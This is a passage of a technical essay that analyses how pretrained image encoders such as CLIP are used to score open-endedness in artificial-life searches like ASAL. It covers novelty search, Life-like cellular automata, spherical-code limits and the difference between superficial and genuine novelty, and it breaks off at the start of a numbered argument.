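# Superficial novelty in embedding-based measures of open-endedness

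## How automated searches for artificial life use pretrained embeddings

Embedding-based measures of open-endedness score how much new material a system keeps producing. To compute one, a researcher passes the system's outputs, usually images, through a neural network already trained on a large collection of pictures or text. The network turns each output into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and outputs count as more different the farther apart their embeddings are. Researchers in artificial life, which studies living systems by simulating them, use these scores to pick out promising simulations when there are far too many for anyone to watch.

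Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing new and interesting things. Biological evolution has done this for billions of years, while artificial worlds tend to stop. In Tierra, an early system in which self-replicating programs compete for resources on a virtual computer, parasites evolved, followed by hosts immune to them. But Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing novelty, as Lehman and Stanley recount in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011).

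The main difficulty is defining "interesting". *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the word with something closer to a statistical test. An observer watches a system's outputs and keeps a model that predicts later ones. The system is novel if, for a model frozen at any moment, there are always less predictable outputs still to come. It is learnable if a longer history improves the predictions. An open-ended system must be both. A television showing random static isn't novel in this sense, because the observer soon learns what static is like and then sees nothing new. A television that keeps jumping to an arbitrary new channel continues to surprise the observer, but it isn't learnable because past channels don't help predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. An engineering student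 can learn a great deal from a stream of aircraft designs, while a mouse learns nothing. The paper treats the choice of observer as a very important free parameter.

One reason to automate the search for artificial life is that nobody can reliably predict a simulation's behaviour from its rules. Sakana AI, a company that helped develop the central search method in this area, says the most compelling simulations took months, if not years, to design by hand. A computer can run thousands of candidates in that time, but it needs a way to tell which ones are worth examining further.

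### Novelty search

The idea of scoring novelty as a distance is older than the pretrained networks that now supply the distances. Lehman and Stanley developed an evolutionary algorithm, novelty search, that ignores the goal of a task altogether and rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. It needs a behaviour descriptor, which is a short numerical summary of what a candidate did, and an archive, which stores the descriptors of past candidates that were unusual when they appeared. A candidate's novelty is its mean distance to its nearest neighbours. In the notation of Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, slightly simplified:

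$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}\big(\phi(x), \phi(v_i)\big)$$

Here x is the candidate, φ is the function that maps a candidate to its descriptor, and v₁ to v_k are the k candidates closest to x in the archive and the current population. A large ρ means that x is in a sparsely visited region. The algorithm selects the candidates with the highest ρ to reproduce, and the archive makes the search less likely to return to regions it has already visited.

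Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends that lead towards the exit without reaching it. The descriptor was the spot where the robot stopped. Novelty search solved the hard version of the maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when evolution rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit.

That success depended heavily on the descriptor. In one variation, Lehman and Stanley kept the algorithm and the maze but described each robot by its distance from the exit, and the count fell to 11 of 40. Robots stuck in opposite corners can be equally far from the exit, so the search treated them as the same and lost the partial progress each had made. The amount of detail mattered much less. A descriptor of 400 numbers, recording 200 positions along the route, worked about as well as the single end point. Rounding the end point to a four-by-four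 grid made the search roughly three times slower, but it still worked.

The opposite mistake is to reward differences that have nothing to do with the task. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could keep producing new behaviours by stopping at different points in the empty space outside. In an example from Doncieux and colleagues, behaviour is described by the direction the robot faces at the end, so a robot can produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot.

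So researchers have to choose the space, and for years they designed it by hand for each problem. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls this the most challenging aspect of the method. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the subjectivity of the choice compromises what novelty search can achieve. An alternative is to learn the space from data. In *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019) searched for varied patterns in the space of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. However, this kind of autoencoder learns only from images of the simulation under study.

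### The simulations

A substrate is a family of simulations that differ only in their parameters. Each simulation has a way to set up a starting state, a rule that turns one state into the next, and a step that renders a state as an image. A rollout is one run from a starting state, sampled as a series of frames. Five substrates come up repeatedly in this literature.

Life-like cellular automata run on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The best known is Conway's Game of Life, written B3/S23 because a dead cell is born if it has three live neighbours and a live cell survives if it has two or three. A live or dead cell can have zero to eight live neighbours, so each rule covers eighteen cases with two possible outcomes each. There are therefore 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules, few enough for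 a computer to try them all. A small change to a rule can matter a great deal. For example, B36/S23, which adds one digit to Conway's rule, supports a small pattern that copies itself.

Lenia is a continuous version of the Game of Life. Cells take real-number values, and each cell changes according to a weighted sum over a wide circular neighbourhood. As Chan describes in *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (2020), the weights form a ring, a smooth function converts the sum into growth or decay, and the cell changes by a small fraction of that amount at each step. The resulting patterns look like soft, gliding micro-organisms. *Lenia* (Chan, 2018) catalogued more than 400 "species" in 18 families, many of which came from an evolutionary search partly guided by a person.

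Boids, which Craig Reynolds published in 1987, simulates flocking. Each bird-like object steers in response to its neighbours, and a flock forms without a leader. In the version discussed here, 128 boids share one small neural network. For each boid, the network takes the positions and velocities of 16 neighbours and outputs how far to turn left or right. The substrate is the set of all possible weights for that network.

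Particle Life simulates several thousand particles on a plane. The particles come in a few types, each drawn in a different colour, and a table sets how strongly each type attracts or repels every other. The table need not be symmetric, so green particles can be attracted to yellow ones while yellow particles are repelled by green ones. These asymmetries produce clusters that move and reorganise themselves.

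Neural cellular automata replace the hand-written rule with a neural network that every cell runs on its own small neighbourhood. In the original design (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020, *Growing Neural Cellular Automata: Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*), each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour and a fourth marks whether it is alive. The other twelve have no fixed meaning and never appear on screen, but the cells use them to coordinate growth.

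### Encoders and cosine similarity

An encoder is a pretrained network that maps an image or a text to a vector, and that vector is the embedding. Similarity between embeddings is usually cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert \, \lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. It has no natural unit, so a similarity of 0.9 is hard to interpret without other similarities from the same encoder for comparison.

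The meaning of the angle between two embeddings depends on how the encoder was trained. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on images and their captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, most of them words and phrases common in English Wikipedia. They then trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step compares every image with every caption in a batch of N pairs (they used 32,768), raising the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowering it for the N² − N false ones. This trains the image encoder to keep whatever helps distinguish a picture's caption from thousands of others, but does not particularly favor keeping other details.

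Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue in *DINOv2* that when an encoder learns from text, fine detail may never reach its embeddings, because captions only approximate what is in an image. They trained their encoder, DINOv2, on 142 million images without captions. Two networks, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and training adjusts the student's weights so that its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student must also match the teacher's output on patches hidden from the student. Another term in the training objective pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, so that the embeddings spread out evenly.

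Roughly, CLIP places two pictures close together when similar captions would suit them, and DINOv2 does so when they could be parts of the same picture. Frames from a cellular automaton are also unusual input for both networks. For example, Oquab and colleagues expanded DINOv2's training set by selecting, from 1.2 billion web images, those that resembled existing collections such as ImageNet and Google Landmarks.

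### ASAL

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu et al., 2024; published in *Artificial Life* in 2025) replaces the hand-made descriptor used in novelty search with a pretrained encoder. Kenneth Stanley, who co-invented novelty search, is a co-author. The method, Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL), picks parameters for a substrate, runs the simulation, renders frames, embeds them and computes a score. An optimiser then looks for parameters that score better, or, if the substrate is small enough, the computer tries them all.

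ASAL can run three kinds of search. The first takes a text prompt such as "a caterpillar" and looks for a simulation whose frames have embeddings close to the prompt's, which requires an encoder like CLIP that handles both text and images. The second looks for a simulation with a high open-endedness score, meaning that each frame is far, on average, from the most similar earlier frame in embedding space. The third, called illumination, looks for a set of simulations that are all far apart in embedding space, to show the range of what a substrate can do.

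Kumar and colleagues use a network trained on web images because, they argue, hand-made measures of complexity either cannot be computed or miss what people mean by complexity. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, has both faults, because no algorithm can compute it in general and it is highest for random noise. Assembly theory counts the fewest steps needed to build an object from basic parts, and Kumar and colleagues think that it also falls short of the human notion. They accept that open-endedness is subjective, and write that their formulation "outsources the subjectivity of measuring open-endedness to the construction of the representation function". In the terms of Hughes and colleagues, the encoder takes the place of the observer.

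They give two reasons for trusting the encoder in that role. First, earlier research found that large pretrained networks often represent things in ways that resemble human representations, and some researchers think these networks converge on similar representations of the world as they grow. Second, an encoder trained on very varied images should do better than an autoencoder trained on a single simulation. The encoder is also practical because it works unchanged on any substrate that can be rendered as an image, so researchers don't have to design a new descriptor for each one.

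A drawback is that the score depends only on the rendered image. A difference that the rendering leaves out, such as a change in the twelve hidden numbers of a neural cellular automaton's cells, cannot affect the score until it alters something visible, but a difference that exists only in the rendering can affect it immediately. This limitation matters more as others adopt the measure. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, extended ASAL with a second model that keeps proposing new text targets. They compared two versions of their method partly by an open-endedness score of the same kind, and the averages were 0.052 and 0.049. Interpreting such a small difference requires knowing what affects the score.

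Recolouring the particle types in Particle Life from one frame to the next changes every frame but leaves every attraction and repulsion the same. This is surface variation, a change in how something looks or is worded that doesn't affect the structure, behaviour or meaning under study. It raises the questions of whether surface variation increases the score and whether the choice of encoder determines what counts as new. Kumar and colleagues concluded from their own comparison that the choice of encoder seems not to matter much. That would be a striking contrast with the maze, where changing the descriptor reduced novelty search's successes from 39 to 11.

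## How the open-endedness score works

Novelty search compares each candidate with earlier ones. ASAL's open-endedness score applies this idea to a single simulation rollout, comparing each frame with the frames before it.

### From a rollout to a number

To calculate the score, Kumar and colleagues run a simulation with parameters θ from a random starting state and render n frames as it runs.

Each frame then goes through the encoder. In the code Kumar released, a frame is a 224 × 224 pixel image with three colour channels, or about 150,000 numbers, and CLIP turns it into an embedding of 512 numbers. The symbol zᵢ denotes the embedding of the i-th frame, scaled to length one so that the inner product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity.

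For every frame after the first, the computer works out the similarity to each earlier frame and keeps only the largest value, which belongs to the most similar earlier frame. One minus that value is the frame's novelty, and the score is the average novelty:

$$\mathrm{score}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\Big(1 - \max_{j<i}\; z_i \cdot z_j\Big)$$

Here j runs over the frames before frame i. A score of zero means that every frame's embedding exactly matches that of an earlier frame.

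Kumar and colleagues write this the other way up. They average the similarities themselves and look for the parameters that make the average as small as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{T'<T} \big\langle \mathrm{VLM}_{\mathrm{img}}(\mathrm{RS}^{T}(\theta)),\, \mathrm{VLM}_{\mathrm{img}}(\mathrm{RS}^{T'}(\theta)) \big\rangle\Big]$$

RSᵀ(θ) is the image rendered after T steps, VLM_img is the image encoder, the angle brackets are the inner product, 𝔼 is the average over the sampled times T, and θ* is the winning set of parameters. Lower scores are better in this version. Baid and colleagues subtract the similarity from one, as in the first formula, so that higher scores are better. Both versions rank simulations identically.

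The score is a special case of the novelty formula ρ from novelty search, with k = 1 and an archive that holds every earlier frame of the rollout. (Illumination makes the same comparison between simulations instead of between moments.)

Searching the whole history for a match avoids a weakness of simpler measures, which can stay high when a simulation only repeats itself. For example, a simulation that flips forever between two very different images has a large variance in its embeddings, although nothing new happens after the second frame. Kumar and colleagues report that variance did worse in preliminary experiments. The speed at which the embedding changes has the same weakness, but they do use it to detect when a Lenia simulation has become static and the computer can stop running it.

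The first frame has no earlier frames to compare it with, so anyone using the formula has to decide how to treat it. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025), which applies the same nearest-match rule to generated paintings and their text prompts, sets the first item's novelty to zero. The formula above leaves the first frame out. Giving it a novelty of 1 instead would raise the score of a 32-frame rollout by about 0.03. That wouldn't change the ranking within one experiment, but it would matter a lot when comparing scores between papers, because the averages that Baid and colleagues obtained in Lenia are only about 0.05.

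### A toy example

If an encoder produced only two numbers per image, each embedding of length one would be a point on a circle, described by a single angle. Suppose the four frames of a rollout are at 0°, 18°, 36° and 54°. Each frame after the first is 18° from the nearest earlier frame, so its novelty is 1 − cos 18° = 0.049, and the rollout's score is also 0.049.

If the frames alternate between 0° and 18°, the second frame has a novelty of 0.049 and all later ones have zero. The average novelty is 0.016 after four frames and 0.0016 after 32.

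| Angles of the four frames | Novelty of frames 2, 3 and 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 18°, 36°, 54° | 0.049, 0.049, 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 54°, 36°, 18°, 0° | 0.049, 0.049, 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 0°, 18°, 0°, 18° | 0.049, 0, 0 | 0.016 |
| 0°, 0°, 0°, 54° | 0, 0, 0.412 | 0.137 |
| 0°, 54°, 18°, 36° | 0.412, 0.049, 0.049 | 0.170 |

Suppose the first row comes from a simulated cell that grows a membrane, divides and forms a colony. A second simulation freezes at the start, but its renderer shifts the colours slightly from frame to frame, which moves the embedding through the same four angles. Both simulations score 0.049, so the formula cannot distinguish them. Experiments would be needed to show whether a real encoder responds that strongly to colour.

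In the fourth row, a simulation that stays still and then changes abruptly scores almost three times as much as one that covers the same range steadily. This is because one big jump scores more than several small ones that add up to it. For small angles, 1 − cos x is close to x²/2 (with x in radians), so doubling the size of a step roughly quadruples its novelty.

The last row contains the same four images as the first in a different order, but it scores more than three times as much. In general, the score depends on the order of the frames. If we link each frame to its most similar earlier frame, the links form a tree that connects all the frames. If we define the length of a link as one minus the similarity of its two frames, the total novelty of the rollout is the total length of the links. It therefore can't be less than the length of the shortest tree that connects the same frames. A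 rollout reaches that minimum if each new frame is the remaining one closest to a frame already shown (this is Prim's algorithm, a standard way to build the shortest tree). So for any set of images, the order that proceeds by the smallest steps gets the lowest possible score. That is awkward for a measure of open-endedness, since evolution and growth usually proceed by small steps.

The number of sampled frames affects the score for the same reason. Sampling seven frames instead of four from the steady drift from 0° to 54° makes each step 9° and lowers the score from 0.049 to 0.012, though the simulation is unchanged. The short example in Kumar's code samples eight frames and the main experiment sampled 32, so their scores are not on the same scale.

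### The search through the Life-like rules

Kumar and colleagues tested the score mainly by searching through all the Life-like cellular automata. They did not search Lenia or Boids for open-endedness, because preliminary experiments suggested that novelty is hard to sustain in those systems. They left out neural cellular automata because they suspected that such a flexible substrate might not produce meaningful structure.

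Kumar and colleagues tried all 262,144 Life-like rules. They ran each rule on a 64 × 64 grid from 256 random starting states, in which between 5% and 40% of the cells were alive. Each run lasted 2,048 steps. They sampled 32 time steps from each run, embedded the frames with CLIP and computed the score. This comes to about 67 million runs and 2.1 billion frames.

If the 32 frames were evenly spaced, they were 64 steps apart. Any pattern that repeats every 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps would look static, because every frame would show it at the same point in its cycle. A pattern that repeats every three steps would appear at three different points in its cycle. This probably makes little difference to the ranking, since both kinds of pattern soon stop producing new frames.

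Conway's Game of Life scored in the top 5%. The highest-scoring rules produced patterns that neither died down nor exploded, which Kumar and colleagues connect with the "edge of chaos", the border between frozen and disordered behaviour. They also mapped all the rules by the CLIP embeddings of their final states. The highest-scoring rules formed a small cluster apart from the main group, so the rules whose patterns varied most over time tended to end in images with similar embeddings.

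The Game of Life's rank is reassuring but weak evidence. It's one known case, and a measure that ranked rules at random would put it in the top 5% one time in twenty. A measure that only separated rules that stay active from those that freeze or turn into static would probably rank it well too. The top 5% also contains about 13,000 rules, so thousands could score higher than the Game of Life. The experiment established only that several of the discovered rules scored higher over 2,048 steps from random starts, though Sakana AI describes them as more open-ended than the Game of Life.

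There are also fewer distinct behaviours than rules. As Cohen (2026) explains in *Rule-table structure of life-like cellular automata*, every rule has a dual that behaves identically with live and dead cells swapped. Only 512 rules are their own duals, so there are at most 131,328 distinct behaviours if a rule and its dual count as one. For example, the dual of the Game of Life (B3/S23) is B0123478/S01234678, although the two rules look nothing alike when written down.

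A measure of behaviour should give a rule and its dual the same score, but the experiment did not guarantee this. CLIP may embed a picture and its negative differently. The dual also gets a much worse start, because starting it with 20% of its cells alive is equivalent to starting the Game of Life with 80% alive. At that density, overcrowding kills nearly every cell in the Game of Life, leaving only about 1% alive after one step.

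Some of the high scorers may also be near-copies of one another. Cohen screened uncatalogued rules for dynamics like those of the Game of Life. Every rule that produced a similarly rich set of patterns was a variant of the Game of Life or of HighLife (the B36/S23 rule with the self-copying pattern). The variants differed from the originals only for neighbour counts that never occurred during the simulation.

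### Pixels against CLIP

To test whether the encoder contributes anything, Kumar and colleagues also selected a rule using raw pixels instead of CLIP embeddings. They then traced simulations of the pixel-selected rule, the CLIP-selected rule and the Game of Life through CLIP's embedding space. The pixel-selected rule converged, meaning its later frames stayed close together. The CLIP-selected rule kept moving outward and went farther than the Game of Life.

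The difference probably arises because pixel scores are too high for noise. If two unrelated random grids each have half their cells alive, and live cells are drawn as 1 and dead cells as 0, their cosine similarity is about 0.5. Each new frame of static therefore has a pixel novelty of about 0.5, ten times that of the steady drift in the toy example. With only a tenth of the cells alive, the novelty rises to about 0.9. A pixel score can therefore stay high forever on a simulation that people would find monotonous. An encoder that gives all pictures of static nearly the same embedding avoids this problem, much as the observer in Hughes and colleagues' definition soon stops being surprised by an untuned television.

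However, the comparison is partly circular. The plot uses two axes of CLIP space, and the CLIP-selected rule won the search because its frames spread out in CLIP space, so it was likely to spread out more than the pixel-selected rule. A fairer test would trace both rules in the space of a third encoder, or ask people which rule keeps producing something new. Kumar and colleagues rely on the premise that networks like CLIP represent images much as people do, which the plot doesn't test.

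The choice of substrate also limits what the experiment can show about surface variation. A Life-like automaton has two kinds of cell, and its renderer always draws each kind the same way, so colour drift, the clearest kind of superficial novelty, cannot occur. Texture and layout can still change without any interesting change in behaviour. Baid and colleagues later applied the score to Lenia, where colour varies.

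### Why a fixed embedding runs out of room

Embeddings of length one all lie on the surface of a sphere, which has a finite area. This limits how long any system can keep producing novelty, as measured by a fixed encoder.

A spherical code is a set of unit vectors in which every two are at least some angle α apart. In *New lower bounds on kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*, Gil Fernández, Kim and colleagues (2021) write A(d, α) for the largest number of vectors such a set can contain in d dimensions. On a circle (d = 2), at most 20 points can all be at least 18° apart, because 360/18 = 20.

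A frame is "fresh" here if it lies at least 18° from every earlier frame. Any two fresh frames are therefore at least 18° apart, so a simulation whose embeddings lie on a circle can produce at most 20 of them, however long it runs. Every other frame has a novelty below 0.049.

The same argument works for any angle and any number of dimensions. There are at most A(d, α) fresh frames, and none can have a novelty above 2, the value for two embeddings that point in opposite directions. The remaining frames each have a novelty below 1 − cos α. After n frames, then:

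$$\text{average novelty} \;\le\; \frac{2\,A(d,\alpha)}{n-1} + (1-\cos\alpha)$$

A(d, α) is a fixed number, so the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. In the long run, the average therefore can't stay above 1 − cos α. This holds for any α, however small, so the average must tend to zero.

The running average falls quickly on the circle. Suppose a simulation places its first 20 frames 18° apart, then adds 20 more in the gaps between them, and then another 40 in the gaps that remain. The running average is 0.049 after 20 frames, 0.030 after 40 and 0.016 after 80. Each round halves the angle between a new frame and the nearest earlier one, which divides the new frame's novelty by about four.

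None of this matters much for 32 frames in 512 dimensions. As long as caps of angular radius 18° around the existing embeddings leave part of the sphere uncovered, there is room for another embedding at least 18° from all the others. The number that fit is therefore at least the area of the sphere divided by the area of one cap, which is roughly 10²⁶² in 512 dimensions by Gil Fernández and colleagues' formula for the size of a cap. The embeddings of 32 frames could even all be at right angles to one another, which would give a score of 1. Actual scores in Lenia are about a twentieth of that, so they are not low because of a lack of room on the sphere.

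A substrate's images might differ in only a few of the ways that the encoder can represent, though, so their embeddings may vary along far fewer than 512 dimensions. If they varied within only three dimensions, no more than 162 points could be at least 18° apart, and a long simulation would use them up. Anyone planning a simulation of millions of steps would need to know how many dimensions its embeddings occupy.

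The limit does matter for claims of endless novelty. Sakana AI describes one aim of ASAL as finding simulations that "keep generating novelty forever". A Life-like automaton on a 64 × 64 grid cannot do that, because it has a finite number of states (2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³) and a deterministic rule must eventually return to one of them. With a fixed encoder, the limit would apply even to an infinite grid or to endless video of biological evolution. The average novelty of every system is zero in the long run, so it cannot distinguish a system that keeps producing novelty from one that stopped long ago. At most, a high score shows that a system produced new embeddings quickly over the period sampled.

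Hughes and colleagues' definition avoids this limit because the observer keeps learning. In an alternative version of the definition, the observer compresses the system's outputs and must keep finding additional patterns in the growing history that help it compress later outputs. Such an observer can learn distinctions that it couldn't make at the start, whereas CLIP uses the same weights throughout and represents every frame with 512 numbers.

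Novelty search has already faced a similar problem. It can stop spreading outward, though its advocates often described it as divergent, meaning that it spreads indefinitely. *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (Wiegand, 2020) tested a simple version in a five-dimensional space with no boundary. With every population size tried, within 500 generations the archive had stopped covering new territory and was only filling gaps inside the region it already occupied. Wiegand describes the end point as an ε-net: every point of the space lies within a distance ε of some member of the archive, and no two members are closer together than ε.

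The search in that experiment stalled because small random mutations of existing candidates mostly led back to regions it had already explored. The experiment also measured distance between the candidates' own numbers rather than between their behaviours. So it shows that rewarding distance from the past doesn't guarantee continued expansion, even in an unlimited space, but not that ASAL's searches stall in the same way.

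### What the score leaves out

The score uses only the distance from each frame to its closest predecessor, so it doesn't measure whether one change led to another. Frame order affects the score, as the toy example showed, but not in a way that favours development. Reversing the steady drift leaves its score at 0.049, so a colony that falls apart into a single cell would score the same as a cell that grows into a colony.

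The score also doesn't reward persistence. Suppose one simulation keeps each new structure and builds the next on top of it, while another clears the grid before each new structure appears. The first gets no credit for what it kept, and it may even score lower, because a frame that retains most of the previous one will usually resemble it more. This is a serious gap in a measure inspired by evolution, where later inventions depend on earlier ones.

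The embeddings also mostly leave out motion. The encoder processes each frame as a separate still image, so a moving pattern and an identical stationary one can have the same embedding at any given moment. Movement affects the score only by changing the pattern's position between frames. Kumar and colleagues suggest that encoders trained on video could replace CLIP, which might recover some of this information.

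The score also reflects only what a simulation does from random starting states, so it can miss behaviour that requires a particular start. People have built working computers inside the Game of Life by carefully arranging the cells, but a random start won't produce one. Cohen found rules that support gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, but that rarely or never produced them from random starts. Averaging over 256 starts makes the score a more reliable measure of typical behaviour, but a rule that did something extraordinary from two starts and died out from the rest would get an unremarkable score.

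*The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (Yin, 2026) reuses the published scores for all 262,144 rules and describes them as measuring the diversity of visual patterns. This description is more accurate than "open-endedness" because the score depends only on rendered images.

Sometimes the search can also change the renderer. Kumar and colleagues note that this is necessary when a simulation's internal numbers have no obvious visual meaning, as in neural cellular automata. An open-endedness search over such a substrate could then raise the score by finding a renderer that exaggerates small differences rather than a more interesting rule. Holding the renderer fixed during the search would prevent this.

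Even with a fixed renderer, the cause of a visible change is ambiguous. In ordinary Particle Life, a drift in colour is only a change in the rendering. Sakana AI also built a variant, Particle Life++, in which the simulation's rules change the particles' colours and with them how they interact, so a shift from green to yellow is a change in behaviour. If the frames look the same in both simulations, CLIP produces the same embeddings and the scores are equal.

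## What separates superficial from genuine novelty

An image alone can't show whether a change is superficial, as the two versions of Particle Life illustrate. A researcher also has to decide which outputs count as the same, and that decision depends on what they want to find out.

### A definition

Superficial novelty is a large distance between the embeddings of two outputs that count as the same for a stated purpose, where distance is one minus cosine similarity. For someone cataloguing Lenia creatures, a large distance between a blue and a red picture of the same creature would be superficial novelty. Missed novelty is the opposite case, a small distance between outputs that count as different, such as two species with similar outlines but different ways of moving.

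Cosine similarity has no natural unit, so calling a distance "large" requires a reference. The obvious reference is the distances that the same encoder gives for outputs that count as different. A researcher can test the encoder by repeatedly drawing one pair of outputs that count as the same and one pair that count as different. If the matching pair is always closer, distance separates the two kinds of pair perfectly, and if it is closer only half the time, distance does no better than chance.

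In the open-endedness score, a frame's novelty is its distance from the most similar earlier frame. If any earlier frame counts as the same, all of that novelty is superficial. Otherwise it may be a mixture. When a cell divides while the renderer turns it from blue to red, both changes can add to the distance. The part that doesn't depend on the surface is

$$g_i = \min_{j<i}\;\min_{x' \sim x_i,\; y' \sim x_j} d(x', y')$$

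Here x′ is any version of the new frame that counts as the same, y′ is any such version of an earlier frame, and gᵢ is the smallest distance between any x′ and any y′. The versions include the actual frames, so gᵢ can't exceed the new frame's ordinary novelty, and the difference between the two is the superficial part. For colour, a researcher could estimate this part by redrawing every frame in many palettes. The palettes would have to keep different states distinguishable, because a palette that drew everything in black would reduce every distance to zero.

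The judgement also has to sort outputs into classes, so that if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z. Casual impressions of similarity don't do this. A cell that grows slowly into a colony looks the same from each frame to the next. If that made consecutive frames count as the same, every frame would count as the same as the first, and the rollout would contain nothing new. Counting the cells gives a definite boundary, even if its exact position is somewhat arbitrary.

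### Variation, innovation and emergence

Two taxonomies from artificial life offer a more principled way to draw the boundaries. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues argue in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (2016) that calling something new requires a model of the system, which describes the things in it and how they interact. The meta-model is the set of concepts available for writing that description, and they compare it to the key of a map.

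A change that fits the existing model is a variation, such as a change in the size of a finch's beak or the number of finches. An innovation changes the model by adding or removing a type of thing or a relationship, for example when a new species joins an ecosystem. Emergence requires a new concept in the meta-model, as when single cells first form a multicellular organism. Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended only if it continually produces innovations or emergence. A car in use does not meet this definition, because nothing that happens to it changes the number or kind of its parts.

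Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, adopts the same three levels under new names and illustrates them with simulated creatures.

| What the change requires | Name in 2016 | Name in 2018 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the existing model | Variation | Exploratory | Limbs of a new length |
| A new model built from existing concepts | Innovation | Expansive | Legged walking where creatures had moved only like snakes |
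| New concepts | Emergence | Transformational | Flight where creatures had moved only on the ground |

The two taxonomies differ in how they classify repeated examples of a concept. Banzhaf and colleagues (2016) compare each change with the current model, so only the first example counts as emergence and later ones count as innovations. Taylor compares each change with the model from the start of the run and counts every later example as transformational too, because each one opens up new possibilities. The open-endedness score is closer to Banzhaf and colleagues' taxonomy, since a second flying creature that looks like the first would add little to the score.

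Taylor also counts exploratory novelty as open-ended, because a fixed space can be too large for evolution to exhaust within the lifetime of the universe. But the novelty has to be adaptive, which roughly means that it helps organisms survive or reproduce. The open-endedness score doesn't require this. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) later used the three levels to show the limitations of a simple system that supposedly met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution.

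Variation in this sense differs from surface variation. Beak size matters to a finch, whereas the palette in ordinary Particle Life affects nothing in the simulation. The palette is more like the phase of the moon, which Banzhaf and colleagues mention as something a model of traffic can leave out. A researcher who only wants to exclude changes of palette will still count two beak sizes as different, but one looking for innovations will count them as the same and will then have to call any large distance between them superficial. Both standards are reasonable, but they can lead to opposite judgments of the same score.

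The taxonomies also leave open which model to use. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that a simulation has at least two models. The engineering model specifies the code, and the scientific model describes what an observer sees when the code runs. The engineering model of the Game of Life contains only live and dead cells, so every frame is a variation, but in a scientific model that describes gliders and oscillators, the first glider is something new.

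This explains an apparent conflict. In *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, Stepney (2025) concludes from the 2016 definition that many simulations with fixed code cannot be open-ended, because the code determines the space of possibilities. Yet Banzhaf and colleagues, including Stepney, list large-scale coherent patterns in cellular automata as examples of emergence. Both statements can be true if the first is about the code and the second is about an observer's description of what the code does. ASAL searches through fixed rules, so it can find novelty only relative to the second kind of model, an observer's description.

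### Novelty that an observer can learn

Hughes and colleagues' definition doesn't need a list of types. Their observer has a statistical model at each time t, and ℓ(t, T) is the loss, or error, when that model predicts the output at a later time T. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\;\forall T>t,\;\exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and learnable if

$$\forall T,\;\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

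In words, a frozen model always has harder outputs ahead of it, and a longer history always helps.

Endless noise fails the first condition because later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. In one example, each frame is a 64 × 64 grid whose cells are live or dead with equal probability, and the loss is the number of bits needed to record a frame using the observer's predictions. An observer that expects 60% of the cells to be live needs about 4,217 bits per frame on average. After learning the true proportion, it needs 4,096 bits and has nothing further to learn. The millionth frame then takes the same 4,096 bits as the next one.

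However, the definition doesn't exclude every superficial change. For example, a renderer could move the hue of a frozen simulation around the colour wheel by a random step, typically of 10°, each frame. The best guess for any future hue is the latest one. If the loss is one minus the cosine of the error, its average after h frames is 1 − exp(−σ²h/2), where σ is the typical step size in radians. This is 0.015 after one frame, 0.14 after ten and 0.78 after a hundred. The loss always rises with distance into the future, which satisfies the first condition, and always falls as the observer gets closer to the frame being predicted, which satisfies the second. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts this frozen simulation as open-ended.

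A system whose outputs keep changing only in hue stops being open-ended if the loss ignores hue. Hughes and colleagues say that the choice of loss function represents what the observer finds interesting. For example, a research student reading a series of papers may ignore the fonts and pay close attention to the methods. Their definition therefore still contains a judgement about which differences matter, made through the choice of loss.

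They do require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise the observer could ignore the system's outputs and make up others that happen to be novel and learnable. Embedding-based searches would benefit from the same rule, because a researcher who decides which outputs count as the same only after seeing the results can dismiss any unwelcome high-scoring result as superficial.

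### The argument against any fixed measure

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that no fixed measure can be enough. Their article *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* appeared in a special issue of *Artificial Life*, and Stepney restated the main point in 2025. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A measure of novelty rests on a model of the system, which determines what the measure can register.
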